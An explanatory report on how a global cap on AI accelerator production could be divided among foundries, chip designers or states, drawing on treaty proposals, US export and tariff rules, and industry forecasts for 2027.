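# Assigning AI chip quotas to foundries, to chip designers or to states

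## What would an AI chip quota limit, and who could hold it?

An AI chip quota is a limit on how many AI chips one party may make or order in a given period. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Governments would agree on a global cap on production and then assign shares of it. The shares could go to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs; to chip designers, which order their chips from foundries; or to states, each of which would divide its share among its own firms.

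No AI chip quota is known to be in force, and few people have proposed one in any detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI, two of which include caps on chip production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas as one part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls meant to stop the largest AI training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty, one paragraph of which provides for a limit on annual chip output. Both the pause button and the treaty start with controls on hardware because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make.

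### From a design order to a data centre

Several companies are involved in producing a single accelerator such as Google's TPU v8, which is now entering volume production. The TPU is an in-house accelerator, meaning a chip that a cloud company designs for its own data centres, often with a partner. Google's partners are Broadcom and MediaTek. Through them, Google reserves manufacturing, packaging and substrate capacity in Taiwan more smoothly than Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, according to an analyst at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES in *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

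The order goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry. TSMC uses its 3-nanometre process to print many copies of the logic circuit onto a wafer, a disc of silicon. This requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The wafer is then cut into individual circuits, called dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that will sit beside the logic die. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these three companies are the only HBM producers. The logic and memory become an accelerator only when they are joined in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's main version of it is called CoWoS.

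Contract manufacturers such as Quanta then build boards around the chips. Google relies mainly on the Canadian company Celestica for complete racks, and DIGITIMES expects Foxconn to become a supplier too in the second half of 2027, making at most a tenth of Google's complete servers. The racks serve Google, its cloud customers and large outside buyers such as Anthropic and Meta. An Nvidia GPU takes much the same route, except that Nvidia deals with TSMC directly.

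Chips can take a long time to get from packaging to installation. The research firm TrendForce lists rack assembly among the constraints on shipments, along with shortages of CoWoS capacity, HBM and substrates (聯合新聞網, *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*). A lack of electricity has also left North American data centres with a large backlog of unfinished installations, according to DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026). A chip packaged in one year may not start work until the next, so a quota applied at packaging would give a different annual total from one applied at installation.

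### Many designers, two foundries

In DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), the analyst Stella Weng forecast that 25.951 million accelerators would ship in 2027, up 64.5% from 2026. She expected Nvidia to account for 35.1% of them and Google for 30.9%. She also expected custom chips, chiefly the in-house accelerators of cloud companies, to overtake GPUs for the first time, with 15.262 million units. The forecast puts Amazon next at 2.55 million units and Huawei at 2.1 million, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2,500萬顆 ASIC 出貨首超 GPU*. It also has AMD, Microsoft, Meta and several Chinese cloud companies each more than doubling their shipments from a smaller base.

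Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. That is no longer true by number of chips. A quota on designers would once have applied almost entirely to Nvidia, but by 2027 it would need perhaps a dozen holders.

Manufacturing has stayed concentrated. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of the roughly 26 million accelerators expected in 2027. TSMC's manufacturing processes account for the same share of units: 75.4% on 3-nanometre, 6.6% on 2-nanometre and 3.8% on 4-nanometre. Nearly all the rest, 14.1%, comes from the Chinese foundry SMIC and goes to Chinese packaging firms. If the forecast holds, two foundries will make practically every high-end AI chip in the world. TSMC's share is smaller in the foundry business as a whole, where DIGITIMES expects it to take 71.3% of revenue in 2027,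 according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*.

TSMC's position may loosen first in packaging. Amazon plans to have some of its Trainium 3 chips packaged with Intel's EMIB technology in the first half of 2027, and Google plans the same for its TPU v9 a year later, according to DIGITIMES in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. A treaty that counted chips only at TSMC's packaging lines would miss those chips.

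On 1 December 2026 DIGITIMES cut its 2027 forecast for Nvidia by 500,000 GPUs, lowering the company's projected share to 33.1%, partly because of a new US export rule. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to five more countries (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) and requires data centres to report who rents their computing power. The forecast for the whole industry stayed at about 26 million. Cloud companies are buying more of their own chips, and Nvidia, which has more orders than it can fill, can for the moment send its GPUs to other customers. Export rules like this one restrict where chips may go, but only a production cap would limit how many the world makes.

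### Wafers, dies, accelerators or computing power

The choice of unit affects even which company is biggest. In DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027, Nvidia leads in accelerators but Google leads in servers, with TPU machines making up over 40% of the 4.65 million AI servers expected.

Wafers are the unit closest to a foundry's own bookkeeping, but a 3-nanometre wafer may carry AI chips, phone processors or server processors. DIGITIMES estimates that TSMC will be able to process 257,000 such wafers a month by the end of 2027, for all customers of the process. A cap on these wafers would therefore also need a rule about which chips are made on them and a conversion from wafers to accelerators, which depends on die size and yield. Packaging wafers seemed a more suitable unit when the CoWoS packaging technique was used mostly for AI chips, but AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, both general-purpose server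 processors, now use CoWoS or something like it. DIGITIMES expects these processors to push demand at two other packaging firms, ASE and Amkor, to 466,000 wafers in 2027, five and a half times the 2026 level.

Counting working logic dies removes the problem of yield, but designers can put more than one die into a package, and a rule that counts dies would reward them for making each one larger. Finished accelerators are the most intuitive unit, and the one market researchers use, but an old chip counts as much as a new one. If a designer with a hypothetical quota of 90,000 accelerators a year replaced its product with one three times as powerful, it could triple the computing power it adds each year without exceeding its quota.

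A quota in units of computing power closes that gap. Total processing performance (TPP), a measure that US export rules use, multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Scher and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The factor of 2 is there because each of these operations is a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that has become a common yardstick, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with the factor of 2 already in that figure. Its TPP is therefore

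989 × 16 = 15,824.

A chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would get the same score, so a designer gains nothing by quoting speed at a lower precision. Scher and colleagues call this amount of computing power one H100-equivalent. If the hypothetical quota above were 90,000 H100-equivalents, the designer whose chip had tripled in performance could ship 30,000 chips.

TPP leaves out memory, which can determine how useful a chip is for running large models. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra with less HBM per chip, which would not by itself change their TPP. Scher and colleagues accept this kind of imprecision because they consider operations per second more important than the other specifications.

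Deciding what counts as an AI chip is a harder problem, and it comes before any counting. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. For most of their treaty, they avoid drawing one by regulating clusters. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power is monitored, whatever its makers call it. A production cap cannot work this way, because a chip leaving the factory is not yet part of a cluster and has to be classified on its own. Scher and colleagues suggest looking for large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, at least in current designs, but they leave the precise definition to an annex that has not been written.

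### Holder, counting point and liability

A quota's holder, its counting point and the party liable for a breach are easy to confuse. The holder is the party that receives a share of the cap and answers for exceeding it. The counting point is the place in the supply chain where inspectors measure output against the quota, and it need not be on the holder's premises. The liable party is the company that the law fines or shuts down, which may be neither the holder nor the company where output is counted.

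Suppose Nvidia holds an annual quota of 5 million accelerators, and inspectors count them as they leave TSMC's packaging lines. If the inspectors count 5.2 million in a year, Nvidia has exceeded its quota, even though TSMC packaged every chip. The law might punish Nvidia for placing the order, TSMC for filling it, or both. If Taiwan held the quota instead, inspectors could count the same chips in the same place, but the other treaty members would complain to Taiwan's government, which would then have to act against TSMC under its own laws.

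A treaty can send inspectors into foundries without assigning the quotas to foundries. It does need a rule for attributing each chip to a quota holder, and the supply chain complicates this. DIGITIMES expects Google's partners Broadcom and MediaTek to need about 393,000 CoWoS wafers between them in 2027 as TPU volumes grow. An inspector reading TSMC's order book could therefore find their names instead of Google's. A designer quota would need a rule for whether a TPU counts against Google, which specifies the chip, or against the company that reserved the capacity. State quotas raise the same question between countries, because American engineers may design a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes and that uses Korean memory.

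### What the two proposals provide

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, propose a treaty for a coalition of states led by the US and China. Article VI requires monitoring of chip production, from the fabrication of memory and logic through testing and packaging to assembly, and halts AI chip production at any plant that cannot be monitored. Paragraph 7 adds that the coalition's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". These limits are meant to keep any country from building up so much chip-making capacity, or so large a stock of chips, that it could leave the treaty and develop superintelligence before others could react. They would still allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses.

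The paragraph doesn't specify a holder, a unit or a penalty for the limit. If world output exceeded it, no particular company or country would have broken it. The power to halt production at unmonitored plants would not help, because the excess could come entirely from plants that inspectors watch around the clock. The limit is also optional, and either the US or China could block it, because the council acts by consensus and they are its only initial members. H100-equivalents would be the natural unit for the paragraph's purpose, since the time a country needs to break out depends more on computing power than on the number of chips. The draft defines that unit for other purposes but does not use it here.

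Al Ramiah and colleagues are more specific about who would hold the quotas. Countries or blocs, such as the US, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would each hold a share and divide it among their domestic manufacturers, and an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers would coordinate the totals. The cap is meant to reduce the hardware available for unmonitored training runs and to give regulators time to put safety evaluations and other controls in place. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. They would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which national regulators and international inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data. A company that overproduced or falsified its records could face fines, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software.

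Al Ramiah and colleagues model their proposal on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs and divides them among firms within the country, and on the oil producers' group OPEC, whose members bargain over how much each country may produce. The proposal describes the licensing of firms at some length but contains very little about how governments would agree on national shares, which is likely to be more contentious.

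It is also unclear who the "domestic manufacturers" are. The duty to log wafer batches suggests foundries, but elsewhere Al Ramiah and colleagues list both "chip manufacturers" and "fabs", as if they were different businesses. If the term means foundries, most of the five example governments would have almost no one to give a quota to in 2027, because TSMC is forecast to make nearly all the chips. The only other foundry of any size in this market, SMIC, is in China, which is not one of the examples. The outcome would change if "domestic" meant the plant's location rather than its owner's nationality, because TSMC also manufactures in the United States.

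The two purposes imply caps of very different size. A cap that only slows growth could be a little below the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027, while a cap near replacement level would have to be far lower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. Scher and colleagues put the life of a chip at a few years. Assuming four years, replacing that stock would take about 5 million chips a year, or about a fifth of the 2027 forecast. That share rises with each year of uncapped production, because there are more chips to replace.

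## How would a quota on foundries work?

Under a foundry quota, each company that manufactures AI chips, such as TSMC or SMIC, would receive a yearly allowance. Before accepting an order, TSMC would have to decide whether the design met the treaty's definition of an AI chip. If it did, TSMC would record the order in a ledger and subtract it from its allowance. Other orders would go ahead as they do today. Once the allowance ran out, TSMC would not start making any more AI chips until the next year, but it could keep making phone chips and server processors on the same lines.

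The quota would have to apply when a foundry starts wafers rather than when it ships chips. A 3-nanometre wafer spends months in the factory, so a foundry that stopped only after shipping its last permitted chip would still have many more in process. It would therefore count an order against its quota when it started the first wafers, using an estimate of how many accelerators they would produce, and correct the count later.

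### From wafers to accelerators

The estimate comes from a short formula:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator.

Suppose a foundry starts 100,000 wafers for one AI chip in a year. Each wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work, and each accelerator contains two. (All figures in this example are invented.) The foundry then gets

100,000 × 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 = 2,100,000 accelerators.

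An allowance for this output could be set at 100,000 wafers, 2.1 million accelerators or, if each die performs like one H100, the TPP of 4.2 million H100s. The three allowances permit the same output only while the chip and the factory stay the same. The table shows how much computing power, in millions of H100-equivalents, the foundry could produce under each allowance after a single change to either.

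| Change | Allowance of 100,000 wafers | Allowance of 2.1 million accelerators | Allowance of 4.2 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Yield rises to 80% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Each die becomes twice as fast | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Each accelerator has four dies | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.2 |

A wafer allowance rewards the foundry for improving its yield. At an 80% yield, it could make 2.4 million accelerators from the same number of wafers. Under an accelerator allowance, the same improvement would let it make its 2.1 million accelerators from 87,500 wafers and sell the other 12,500 to phone companies. The accelerator allowance works worst when designers put more dies into each package, because using four dies instead of two would double the computing power, as long as the foundry had 200,000 wafers available.

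The number of chips per wafer also differs between designs on sale at the same time. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now going to smartphones would be enough for about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Google TPU v7s, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. A quota set in wafers would therefore allow about twice as many TPUs as Rubins, and a foundry could fill a quota set in accelerators with far fewer wafers by making TPUs.

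Only the TPP allowance holds computing power steady in every row of the table, but it also needs the most information from outside the foundry. TSMC knows how many wafers it has started, but it is the packager that knows how many dies go into each accelerator. The designer supplies the peak speed, and US export rules take the highest figure that the manufacturer claims for the chip. A foundry with a TPP allowance would be responsible for a number it had not measured, and it would have a reason to understate its yield.

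Independent testing could supply the missing measurement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already requires it for one group of chips, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip can go from the United States to China, a US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the chip's TPP and other specifications. The laboratory may test a sample of its choosing from each batch. A foundry would have to record an order in the ledger months before there was a chip to test, so the result could be used to correct the entry later but not to make it in the first place.

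### Phone chips and accelerators on the same lines

The foundry first has to decide which orders this arithmetic applies to. SemiAnalysis estimates that just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output goes to AI in 2026 and projects 86% for 2027, as The Decoder reports. At 86%, about 221,000 of the 257,000 wafers a month in the DIGITIMES forecast would go to AI and 36,000 to everything else. These numbers are rough because they combine two forecasters' figures and because SemiAnalysis's "AI-related" wafers may include some chips that are not accelerators.

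Even so, a foundry with no allowance left probably could not fill its lines with phone chips instead. A cap that halved AI production would free capacity for about 110,000 wafers a month, three times what all the other customers combined would be using. With very expensive equipment standing idle, the foundry would have a strong incentive to accept a customer's claim that a borderline design was not an AI chip.

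A foundry would also often have trouble checking a chip's performance. TSMC knows which process a customer has ordered and how large each die is, but it can't tell from this how fast the finished chip will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, that performance is difficult to work out from the file anyway, and that the foundry may never handle the finished product if another company packages the chip. Some customers also lie, and the bureau had seen persistent attempts by Chinese and other buyers to get round its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

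Earlier US rules relied on foundries to look for warning signs. From October 2023, a foundry had to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits, so this warning sign did not help foundries identify those orders.

A quota's definition could start from the limits themselves. The main US category of controlled AI chips begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. It also includes slower chips, down to a TPP of 1,600, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the advanced logic dies in square millimetres, so this second test covers small, fast dies that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

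Chips below 4,800, however, are exempt if the designer neither made nor marketed them for data centres. Two identical dies could therefore fall into different classes because their designers advertise them differently, which no foundry can determine from a wafer. A quota could drop the exemption, but it would then count some chips that people buy for games or video editing.

### The US due-diligence rule

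The 2025 rule addresses the foundry's lack of knowledge by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, including every 3-nanometre phone chip, is a controlled AI chip for data centres. Unless it has one of three kinds of evidence to the contrary, it must meet all the licence requirements for controlled AI chips when it exports the chip. Packaging companies have the same duty.

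A datasheet from a trusted designer is one kind of evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, MediaTek and Google's parent company Alphabet. If one of them states a TPP and performance density below the limits, the foundry may treat the chip as uncontrolled. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries can qualify as "authorised" without being on the list if they give the foundry details about themselves. The foundry reports to the bureau every quarter on the controlled chips it makes for these companies, listing the product names and quantities sold.

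The foundry can also attest that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if it packages the chip itself outside China, Macau and other restricted countries. If another company packages the chip, it can attest to this instead, provided it is one of 24 approved packagers. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

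To count transistors, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the greatest number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process could fit 200 million, a die of 140 square millimetres could hold at most 28 billion transistors and would pass. A die of 160 square millimetres could hold 32 billion, so the foundry would have to estimate the real number from the design file, using standard verification software. The bureau preferred process and transistor count to performance because the foundry can confirm the process immediately and the transistor count by talking to the packager.

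A quota could use the same presumption. The foundry would count every advanced logic chip against its allowance unless it had evidence that the chip was not an AI chip. Phone chips would usually be easy to exempt. A large server processor might exceed the transistor limit without being an AI chip, so its exemption would depend on the designer's datasheet.

Those datasheets would be less trustworthy under a quota. The approved list is based on the judgement that a company with a good export record is unlikely to pass chips to China under a false description. Nvidia and Google have little to gain from such fraud, but under a quota they could get more chips by having a design classed as something else. The foundry would also profit from the misclassification. Even a datasheet that is good enough for export control would therefore need an outside check before the chip could be exempted from the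 quota.

The rule offers a good argument for placing duties on foundries. The bureau made them do the reporting because only a few companies can make these chips, while far more companies design and package them. It expected the whole system to produce only 375 extra licence applications a year. But the quarterly reports cover only authorised designers, so a quota would have to extend them to companies like Nvidia, which account for most of the chips.

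The latest amendment kept the presumption, but the bureau has delayed one of the stricter stages. Authorised designers were supposed to apply for approved status by 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly because the agency needed more time to process applications. After that date, a designer keeps authorised status for only 180 days from its application, so the last designers would lose it at the end of June 2027 unless they had been approved. The bureau expects the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

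### When another company does the packaging

TSMC can count the transistors in a package that it assembles itself, but not in the Trainium 3 chips that Intel is due to package for Amazon. More dies may leave TSMC unpackaged in future, because CoWoS packaging capacity was still very short in July 2026 and outside packagers were expanding (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

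The Bureau of Industry and Security describes how a customer could get around the transistor limit by ordering a die with slightly fewer transistors and then hiring a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the performance thresholds. In a hypothetical case, three dies of 12 billion transistors would each look harmless to the foundry, but the package would contain 36 billion. The rule therefore adds up the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the final package, so the foundry has to rely on the packager.

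A foundry quota would also depend on packagers' records. TSMC might hold the allowance and face the penalty for exceeding it, while only a packager such as ASE or Amkor had a reliable record of what became of TSMC's dies. One solution would be to count every die against TSMC's allowance when it leaves the factory, as if it were going into an accelerator, and to restore the allowance if an approved packager reports that the die went into something else. TSMC would then have a reason to choose packagers that report promptly. But dies waiting for packaging would temporarily use up part of its allowance, and in a tight year its customers would complain.

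If TSMC and Samsung each made one of the two logic dies in an accelerator, an allowance counted in accelerators would need a rule for dividing it between them. An allowance counted in TPP would be simpler, because the US formula already adds up the TPP of each processing unit on a chip. The TPP of each die could count towards the allowance of the foundry that made it.

### Samsung, Intel and a possible Terafab

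Samsung and Intel manufacture their own designs as well as their customers'. When TSMC makes a chip for Nvidia, there is a purchase order and an invoice, and Nvidia's records should match TSMC's. There need not be any such records when Intel makes an accelerator for itself. A quota ledger based on sales would omit that chip until Intel sold it, and would never include it if Intel put it in its own data centre. A ledger based on wafer starts would include the chip in either case.

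The due-diligence rule was not written for this case. The Bureau of Industry and Security first describes foundries as manufacturers of chips "designed by another party", which would exclude Intel's own products, but the formal definition later in the rule has no such limit. Intel is both an approved designer and an approved packager, so it can supply the evidence that releases its own chips. Samsung and TSMC are approved only as packagers. The rule covers exports and transfers, so it would not count a chip that a company makes and uses in the same building.

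If a treaty gave Samsung a single allowance for its own chips and its customers', every accelerator Samsung made for itself would leave one fewer for customers, who might reasonably prefer a foundry that does not compete with them. Separate allowances would prevent this, but some authority would have to set the size of each. Past output would be a poor guide for Samsung or Intel. Shares based on the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027 would keep both companies out of the market for as long as the cap lasted.

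Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, would be even harder to fit into a foundry quota. Musk has said that his companies would build and run it themselves, and that TSMC might sublease part of the site. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied in October 2026 that talks were continuing but that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC", according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. If TSMC ran it, the output would count against TSMC's allowance. If Musk's companies ran it, they would be a new foundry with no past output, making chips for their own use. An allowance based on past production would then give them nothing, while one based on planned capacity might give them more than TSMC, since Morningstar analysts estimate that matching the project's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity.

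### The US–Taiwan tariff quota

A trade arrangement of early 2026 bases an import allowance on planned capacity. The allowance exempts imports from duties under Section 232, the US law that permits tariffs on national-security grounds. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, a Taiwanese company building chip factories in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factories' planned capacity without paying these duties during the approved construction period. The multiple falls to 1.5 once the factories are complete.

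Importers can still legally exceed the quota, but they pay a reduced duty on the excess. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, says in 聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅* that this duty is at most 15%, with no other duties added. An AI chip quota with the same design would amount to a tax on chips above the quota, and a 15% tax would not stop production when buyers will pay almost any price for accelerators.

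The drop from 2.5 to 1.5 need not reduce the total a company can supply duty-free. A hypothetical company building a US factory for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction. When the factory opens, the import allowance falls to 30,000, but the factory makes another 20,000 inside the country, so the company can still supply 50,000 without paying duty. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* reports an estimate by the Bernstein analyst Mark Li that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be duty-free once 40% of its capacity was in the United States. The 1.5 multiple explains this estimate, since the 60% of capacity remaining in Taiwan would be 1.5 times the 40% in the United States.

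The formula gives companies a reason to build factories, as the US government intends. TSMC announced a further $100 billion of US investment after the deal, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), and its total is now $265 billion. The same formula would defeat the purpose of a production cap, because a foundry could raise its allowance by planning another factory. Governments could fix the world total and use capacity only to share it out, but foundries would then compete to build plants that the cap would leave partly idle.

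So far the tariff quota has had almost no practical effect. The US has applied a 25% duty to certain AI chips, including the H200, since January 2026, but with broad exemptions for chips used in US data centres (Geo News, *New trade deal cuts tariff and boosts Taiwan's chip exports to US*). *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, because of these exemptions, importers paid little or no duty on the $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of the year.

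Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to US manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Washington had not announced it as of 26 November (The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*). The Commerce Department's fact sheet also gives the multiples without a unit for "capacity", which could be wafers, chips or something else.

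If the broad tariff arrives, TSMC will often not be the company that pays it. Taiwanese chipmakers say they mostly ship to assembly companies, and that customers further down the chain work out the tariff on the finished product (聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*). An allowance in TSMC's name would be of limited use unless it still applied to a chip inside a server that Quanta had assembled and Google was importing.

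In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a plan that would allow this. TSMC could grant tariff exemptions to its US customers, and could grant more of them the more it invested in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the likely beneficiaries, but the plan was still changing and needed the president's approval, according to TechSpot. TrendForce and The Asia Business Daily give much the same account, but both draw on the *Financial Times*, so they do not confirm it independently. The tariff was still unannounced in late November, so the scheme was not yet in operation.

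The exemptions would help TSMC keep important customers, as an opinion piece in September pointed out (The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026)). Samsung and SK Hynix have no such formula, only a promise to South Korea that its terms will be no less favourable than those of future agreements covering a comparable volume of trade. Cheng says that Taiwan's government helps Taiwanese companies investing in the United States to negotiate their quotas with the Commerce Department. Even a quota that belongs to a company may therefore depend on how well its government bargains.

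A foundry quota for AI chips could work in the same way, with TSMC dividing its yearly allowance among Nvidia, Google, Amazon and its other customers so that each has a fixed number of chips for the year. This would be close to a quota on designers, except that a private company would set the shares.

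## How would a quota on chip designers work?

Under a designer quota, the treaty would give Nvidia, Google, Amazon and each of the other designers a yearly allowance that they could use at any foundry. When Nvidia placed an order with TSMC, it would attach a permit, issued by a central register, for the number of accelerators it expected to receive. TSMC would refuse to start wafers for an AI chip without a permit, but it would have no quota of its own. If Nvidia moved half the order to Samsung, half the permit would transfer to Samsung too.

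The register would provisionally subtract each order from the designer's allowance and correct the entry when the chips leave the packaging line, much as a foundry's ledger would. If the yield were higher than expected, the designer might have to keep the surplus chips in supervised storage until next year's allowance covered them, even though designers have little control over yield.

A designer quota would leave foundries free to compete. Samsung, Intel or a future Terafab would not need a record of past output, because any designer could bring its allowance to them. Amazon's plan to have Intel package some Trainium 3 chips would not affect anyone's quota. But every foundry and packager would have to report to the same register, because a designer could otherwise use its whole allowance at TSMC and again at Samsung.

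### The companies that would hold quotas

In the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027, four designers account for about 84% of all high-end accelerators.

| Designer | Accelerators in 2027 (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.1 | 35% |
| Google | 8.0 | 31% |
| Amazon | 2.6 | 10% |
| Huawei | 2.1 | 8% |
| AMD, Microsoft, Meta, Chinese cloud companies and others | 4.2 | 16% |

These figures predate DIGITIMES's cut to its Nvidia forecast, so some of the other designers' figures must now be a little higher.

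If the treaty based quotas on past output, the choice of baseline year would matter a great deal. TrendForce expects Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs to grow by about 30% in 2026, according to udn's *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*. AMD's push with its MI400 series began only in the second half of that year, about when Amazon started moving to Trainium 3. A 2026 baseline would therefore include only a few months of AMD's new product. A future baseline year would give every designer a reason to order as many chips as it could before the year ended.

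A designer quota limits what each designer can have made, but not what any one company can buy. Microsoft and Meta would receive small allowances for their own designs because, as TrendForce notes, most of their AI servers still use GPUs. They could keep installing very large numbers of accelerators, which would count against Nvidia's or AMD's quota.

The US list of approved designers would not help with Huawei and the Chinese cloud companies, because the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A treaty that included China would need a register that the US and Chinese governments both accepted.

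The shares could also be based on packaging capacity, but not very well. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, with Nvidia the largest customer, according to 聯合新聞網. Its figure of 393,000 wafers for Broadcom and MediaTek, which handle Google's TPUs, would be 18% of the total, well below Google's 31% of accelerators. A large package takes up more of a wafer than a small one, so a designer's share of wafers need not match its share of accelerators. The 393,000 might also be only the growth in demand, since DIGITIMES compares it with an increase of 400,000 for Nvidia.

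A quota based on packaging wafers would probably also reward AMD for making server processors, which the cap does not cover. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS capacity in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). The bank attributes the shift to demand for processors that run AI agents. These probably include AMD's Venice server processor.

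### Who designed a Google TPU?

The table counts TPUs as Google's, but TSMC may record the orders under another company's name. Google specifies the chip, and Broadcom and MediaTek help turn the specification into a layout that TSMC can manufacture. Analysts quoted in udn's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* expected TPU demand for TSMC's packaging in 2027 to come mainly from Broadcom and MediaTek, and called one version of the next TPU "Broadcom V9". DIGITIMES uses both conventions, crediting the finished chips to Google and the packaging wafers to its partners. Using both does no harm in market research, but under a quota the choice of convention would decide who held the rights to about 8 million accelerators a year.

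A quota on designers could assign each chip to the owner of its design. Google would then hold the quota for every TPU and could change partners without losing it. However, inspectors would have to read the contracts, because Google might own the architecture while Broadcom owned some of the chip's circuits. Contracts can also transfer a design to a new company, which might be a shell set up to claim quota.

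The treaty could instead count the chip against the quota of whoever orders it from the foundry. This would be much easier to check, since the foundry knows who pays it. But Google would hold no quota for TPUs ordered by its partners, and Broadcom would decide how to divide its quota between Google and its other customers. If Google moved a TPU from Broadcom to MediaTek, the quota would stay with Broadcom.

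An outsider could most easily identify the designer by the brand on the finished chip, which would usually lead to Google. However, the foundry needs a permit when it starts the wafers, months before anyone prints a name on the package. A brand is also easy to change, and a chip that stays in its designer's own data centres doesn't need one.

Ownership seems the best basis, provided that the company placing the order must declare the owner. Broadcom would name Google on the permit for each TPU order, Google would confirm this, and both would be liable for a false declaration. The quarterly reports that foundries send to the Bureau of Industry and Security already name the authorised designer behind each product. The bureau has not had to decide which company counts as the designer of TPUs, because it accepts datasheets from Alphabet, Broadcom and MediaTek alike.

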